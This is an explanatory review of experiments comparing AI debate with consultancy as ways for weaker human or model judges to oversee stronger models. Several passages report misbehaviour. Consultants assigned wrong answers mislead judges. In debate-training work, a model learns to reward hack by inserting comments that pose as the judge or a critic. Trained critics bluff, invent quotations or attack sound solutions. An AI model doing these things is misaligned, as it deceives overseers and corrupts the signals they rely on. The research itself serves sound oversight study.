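Experiments can show whether an opponent helps real judges, who tire, misread and hold opinions of their own. Most of them compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears from one adviser with no opponent. Consultancy is the usual stand-in for unstructured advice, but it differs from ordinary chat in that researchers often make the adviser defend the wrong answer half the time.

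### An adviser with an assigned answer

The first experiments compared debate with no help. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who had read a long text wrote one argument for the right answer to a question about it and one for a wrong answer. Judges who had not read the whole text were no more accurate with the arguments than without them. Later that year, Parrish and colleagues added a round of counter-arguments and again found no gain (*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*).

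*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questioned one person who had to defend either the right or the wrong answer, chosen at random. The exchange ran for as long as the judge wanted. Nineteen people at New York University, 12 of them from its debating team, served as debaters and judges. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the judge could not read, so the judge relied on what the debaters said and on short quotations that the software marked as genuine.

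Michael and colleagues chose this design to imitate the worst case of training on human feedback, in which annotators can't tell true answers from false ones. Judges also gain nothing by deferring, because random assignment means that a judge who accepts every answer is right only half the time.

Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies (p = 0.04), and debates took fewer rounds. Consultants who defended a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, an opponent could have quoted that evidence. Mistakes in debates had other causes, including the honest debater leaving out useful evidence (46% of mistakes) and the judge stopping after a single round (25%).

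When GPT-4 took over as debater and consultant, the difference in judges' accuracy disappeared (78% for debate, 80% for consultancy). GPT-4 was bad at lying, and judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer but only 74% when it defended the right one. A later paper, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), suggests a related problem with assigned sides, which is that a model that has learned something false may defend it better than a model merely told to defend it.

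These judges lacked information, which the debaters could supply by quoting the story. Language models can do this too. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), people judging debates between models were 88% accurate, compared with 60% without help. A layperson with a medical question, by contrast, can often read the evidence but can't interpret it.

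### Letting the adviser choose its side

Random assignment makes debate look better than it would against an adviser that is usually right. The results from Michael and colleagues give a sense of how much. If judges were right 60% of the time when the consultant was wrong, and 74% overall, they must have been right about 88% of the time when the consultant was right. With a consultant that is right on a share p of the questions, and the same rates, their accuracy would be

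0.88p + 0.60(1 − p).

At p = 0.5 this is 74%. At p = 0.86 it is 84%, the same as debate, though the judge would do slightly better by accepting every answer. The calculation is rough, because a real adviser makes its mistakes on harder questions, where judges would probably catch fewer of them.

Fabien Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024) proposed a stronger baseline, in which the adviser picks the answer it will defend. During training, a non-expert reads the answer and its justification and estimates how likely the answer is to be right. That estimate is the adviser's reward. After training, developers can use the adviser's answers without consulting the non-expert again. An adviser trained to convince will pick the right answer whenever the best case for it is more convincing than the best case for the wrong one, even if the adviser would otherwise mislead.

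Roger argues that a single trained adviser can even beat debate when the judge is erratic. Suppose a judge's scores average 0.55 for the case for the right answer and 0.45 for the case for the wrong one, with each score varying randomly with a standard deviation of 0.3. A judge who scores each case once and picks the higher will choose the right answer only about 59% of the time. An adviser trained on thousands of these scores learns that right answers score higher on average, so it picks them every time.

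In the discussion that followed, one critic objected that an argument's persuasiveness depends on the procedure. A non-expert might accept a plausible proof that √3 is irrational, and on another day an equally plausible proof that it is rational. Seeing both together would force them to choose. If the wrong case is more convincing, open consultancy can get every such question wrong, while random assignment still gets about half right. Roger answers that anyone who knew this about a question should toss a coin instead of asking an AI. That is true, but an overseer rarely knows which questions these are.

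A researcher who had used random assignment defended it as a way to measure how much a judge learns from each procedure, and said nobody was recommending it as a way to get answers. Debaters can also choose their sides, so the fair comparison is between open consultancy and open debate.

### When nothing is hidden from the judge

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared debate with a single adviser, using language models as judges. Three of their nine sets of questions relied on an article that only the debaters could read. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and science, the judge had the same information as the debaters, so a weak judge lacked only ability.

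Debate beat consultancy with assigned answers on every set, though Kenton and colleagues say this kind of consultancy is probably a weak baseline. They also compared debate with a judge that answered alone. When the article was hidden from the judge, debate helped every judge except the weakest, but giving the judge the article helped more. When nothing was hidden, GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate, and the change for Gemini Pro 1.0 could have been chance. The weakest judge and a judge that was the same model as the debaters did better alone.

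For the open versions, the researchers reused the debates and consultancies in which a model had defended the answer it would have chosen anyway. The model chose correctly on 84% to 88% of the text questions. Judges who heard from a single adviser were about as convinced when it had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one. In the earlier model of overriding, d and f were therefore about equal, so the judge's verdicts did not help separate the adviser's mistakes from its correct answers.

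Judges noticed far more of the wrong choices with open debate than with open consultancy, but they also rejected more of the right ones. Their overall accuracy was no better with debate, and it was worse on questions with hidden articles. Debate was therefore preferable only if accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, as it may in training.

Kenton and colleagues liken open consultancy to the method in Bowman's experiment, so their comparison of debate with open consultancy is the closest of the early ones to ordinary chat. But their adviser was instructed to persuade and could not change its answer, whereas the assistant in the chat experiment by Recchia and colleagues sometimes corrected itself during the conversation. Kenton and colleagues also used models from 2024 or earlier as judges, and people might question an adviser more effectively.

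### People who start out with the wrong belief

The judges in Michael's experiment had no opinion about the stories before they began. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited people who already held either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. Those with mainstream views switched from a right judgement to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies, compared with 8.6% of debates. When they stayed wrong, consultancy also raised their confidence more than debate did. Across claims about COVID-19 and the climate, debate outperformed consultancy by 4 to 10%.

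In October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues reported a larger set of experiments, with 507 people, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well. One pair was about whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. About half the participants began with a false general belief about their subject, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

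Each participant picked a statement and gave a confidence rating. Some then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of up to 100 words each. Others questioned a single copy, which had to defend one of the statements. Afterwards, both groups chose again.

Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). With consultancy, accuracy barely changed (51.3% before, 48.8% after), but people became more confident. Because half the consultants defended the false statement, a final score near 50% means people agreed with false advice about as often as with true advice. They could ask the consultant anything, so this is direct evidence that questioning one fluent adviser may not help a layperson tell truth from falsehood.

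The gain from debate is less certain than it looks. The percentages correspond to 38 right answers from 92 people before the debate and 53 after it. Guessing would give about 46, so part of the rise could come from people who stopped believing a wrong answer and then guessed. Guessing would also produce 53 or more right answers about one time in 11. Another group read debates and then discussed them with each other. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after reading, before any discussion, though this rise was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Together, the two groups were right 61.3% of the time after reading, which is clearly better than guessing.

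After debate, people's confidence was also a better guide to whether they were right. In these two groups, people who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 gave 28% of the verdicts, and 75% of those verdicts were right. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy.

Ordinary chat might well have produced more right answers than either procedure. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model than the debaters, picked the true statement about 85% of the time before it read any debate. Someone who accepted its answers would easily have beaten the average participant in the debate group, but would not have been overseeing the model. The consultancy group's results show how little protection that person would have had on the questions the model got wrong. In a test closer to free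 chat, Recchia and colleagues showed people an argument for each side before they chatted, and found no significant benefit over chat alone.

Most models that served as judges did not become more accurate. Among those given no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while three other commercial models showed no significant change. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% after debates, a drop that narrowly missed significance, and did significantly worse after consultancy. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after debates. The stronger models probably knew many of the facts already, so they had less to learn than people did. When the researchers instructed models to start from a given belief, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved significantly with debate, but neither scored much above 60%.

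### A critic the judge can use

Debate often seems not to help model judges. In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues studied when it does, using 976 programming problems and 120 abstract puzzles. A strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution and argued for it. In debate, a critic then agreed or disagreed, while in open consultancy the judge heard only the proposer. In both cases, the judge saw the whole problem and the solution and had to decide whether the solution was correct.

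The researchers scored judges by *macro-F1*, which gives equal weight to recognising correct solutions and recognising wrong ones. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct and a judge approves them all. The judge is 70% accurate, but it scores 0.82 on correct solutions and 0 on wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.41. The table shows how much debate changed this score, in points out of 100. It also shows the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it had worked something out for itself instead of summarising what the others said.

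| Proposer and critic / judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

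The first three gains are statistically significant, and the last two differences are not. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the first gain shrank to 7.3 points but remained significant.

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when it had a critic. Because both conditions failed together, it is impossible to tell from these five pairs which one matters more. The strong model was better at checking solutions than at writing them in all five pairs, so that advantage alone was not enough for success.

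Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions. In the successful pairs, they approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about the same share of correct ones. To improve on a very accurate assistant, an overseer needs to catch more errors without rejecting many more correct answers. The critic could give the judge something specific to test, such as an input on which a program fails.

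Later rounds of argument made almost no difference. Judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as those who saw the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. The benefit in this experiment therefore came from one independent critique, and chat users could get something similar by asking another model to assess an answer. But they would need a critic that judges such answers better than they do, and they would still have to check its objection. In a June update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), Elasky and colleagues added mathematics problems and concluded that debate helps only when the judge is above some threshold of capability. If the same is true of people, debate would stop helping an overseer who falls too far behind.

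The comparison is fairer to unstructured advice than earlier ones because the proposer defended its own solution. But the researchers did not let the judge ask questions, after a preliminary test in which doing so had no significant effect on accuracy. The judges were also models, working on problems where a counterexample can prove a solution wrong. Someone deciding whether a headache is harmless can't check the answer that way.

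### Training against a judge

All of these comparisons test models that are already trained, but Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael made early progress with models that debated texts hidden from the judge and had to defend assigned answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a stronger model to solve mathematics problems, with nothing hidden from the judge.

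*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward by exploiting errors in the reward calculation. In the baseline, a model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class wrote solutions, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged them. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the model's reward was the share of favourable votes. In debate training, the same model also played a critic, whose reward was the share of unfavourable votes. The judge never changed, and the researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

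The baseline model's rewards kept rising, but its accuracy rose and then fell. It had learned to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. This is strong evidence for the fourth premise of the case against chat, that training on approval rewards whatever convinces the overseer. However, the overseer here was a model, and such comments would probably not fool people.

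With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy did not collapse. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate recovered about

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap. That is only about two percentage points. The lasting accuracy matters more, because developers who lack the true answers can't tell when a model has passed its peak and they should stop training.

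Debate training worked only when the researchers limited the critic's replies to 50, 100 or 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic's replies grew long and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer arguments. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will lead to judge hacking unless developers restrain the players. A drawback of the limit is that a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error.

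Instructing the critic to be honest did not help. Its reward depended on the judge rejecting the solution, so it learned to look for faults in everything, even when it was prompted to confirm correct solutions. When the researchers deliberately weakened the judge, the critic bluffed and made up quotations. Letting the solver reply made the weakened judge more reliable, so a second round can matter in training even though it made no difference in Elasky's tests.

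Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with a less favourable outcome. Their solver became more accurate during training, but the critic learned to attack sound solutions in harsh language, and the weaker judge rejected more and more of them. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the problems were too easy, because the solver could already do most of them at the start. They also think Wells and colleagues made the solver artificially weak by limiting how long it could reason. Both teams found that debate can improve a model's solutions, but they disagree about whether the judge's verdicts remain trustworthy. Untrustworthy verdicts might be acceptable to an overseer who only wants better answers, but not to one who relies on the verdict to decide whether a particular answer is safe to use.

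Kenton and colleagues also tested whether a critic could do better if its reward depended on the truth. The critic learned reasonably well when trained to label solutions as correct or wrong, but improved only slowly when trained to bring the judge to the correct verdict. This was perhaps because the judge's votes were noisy or because the judge tended to stick to its verdict.
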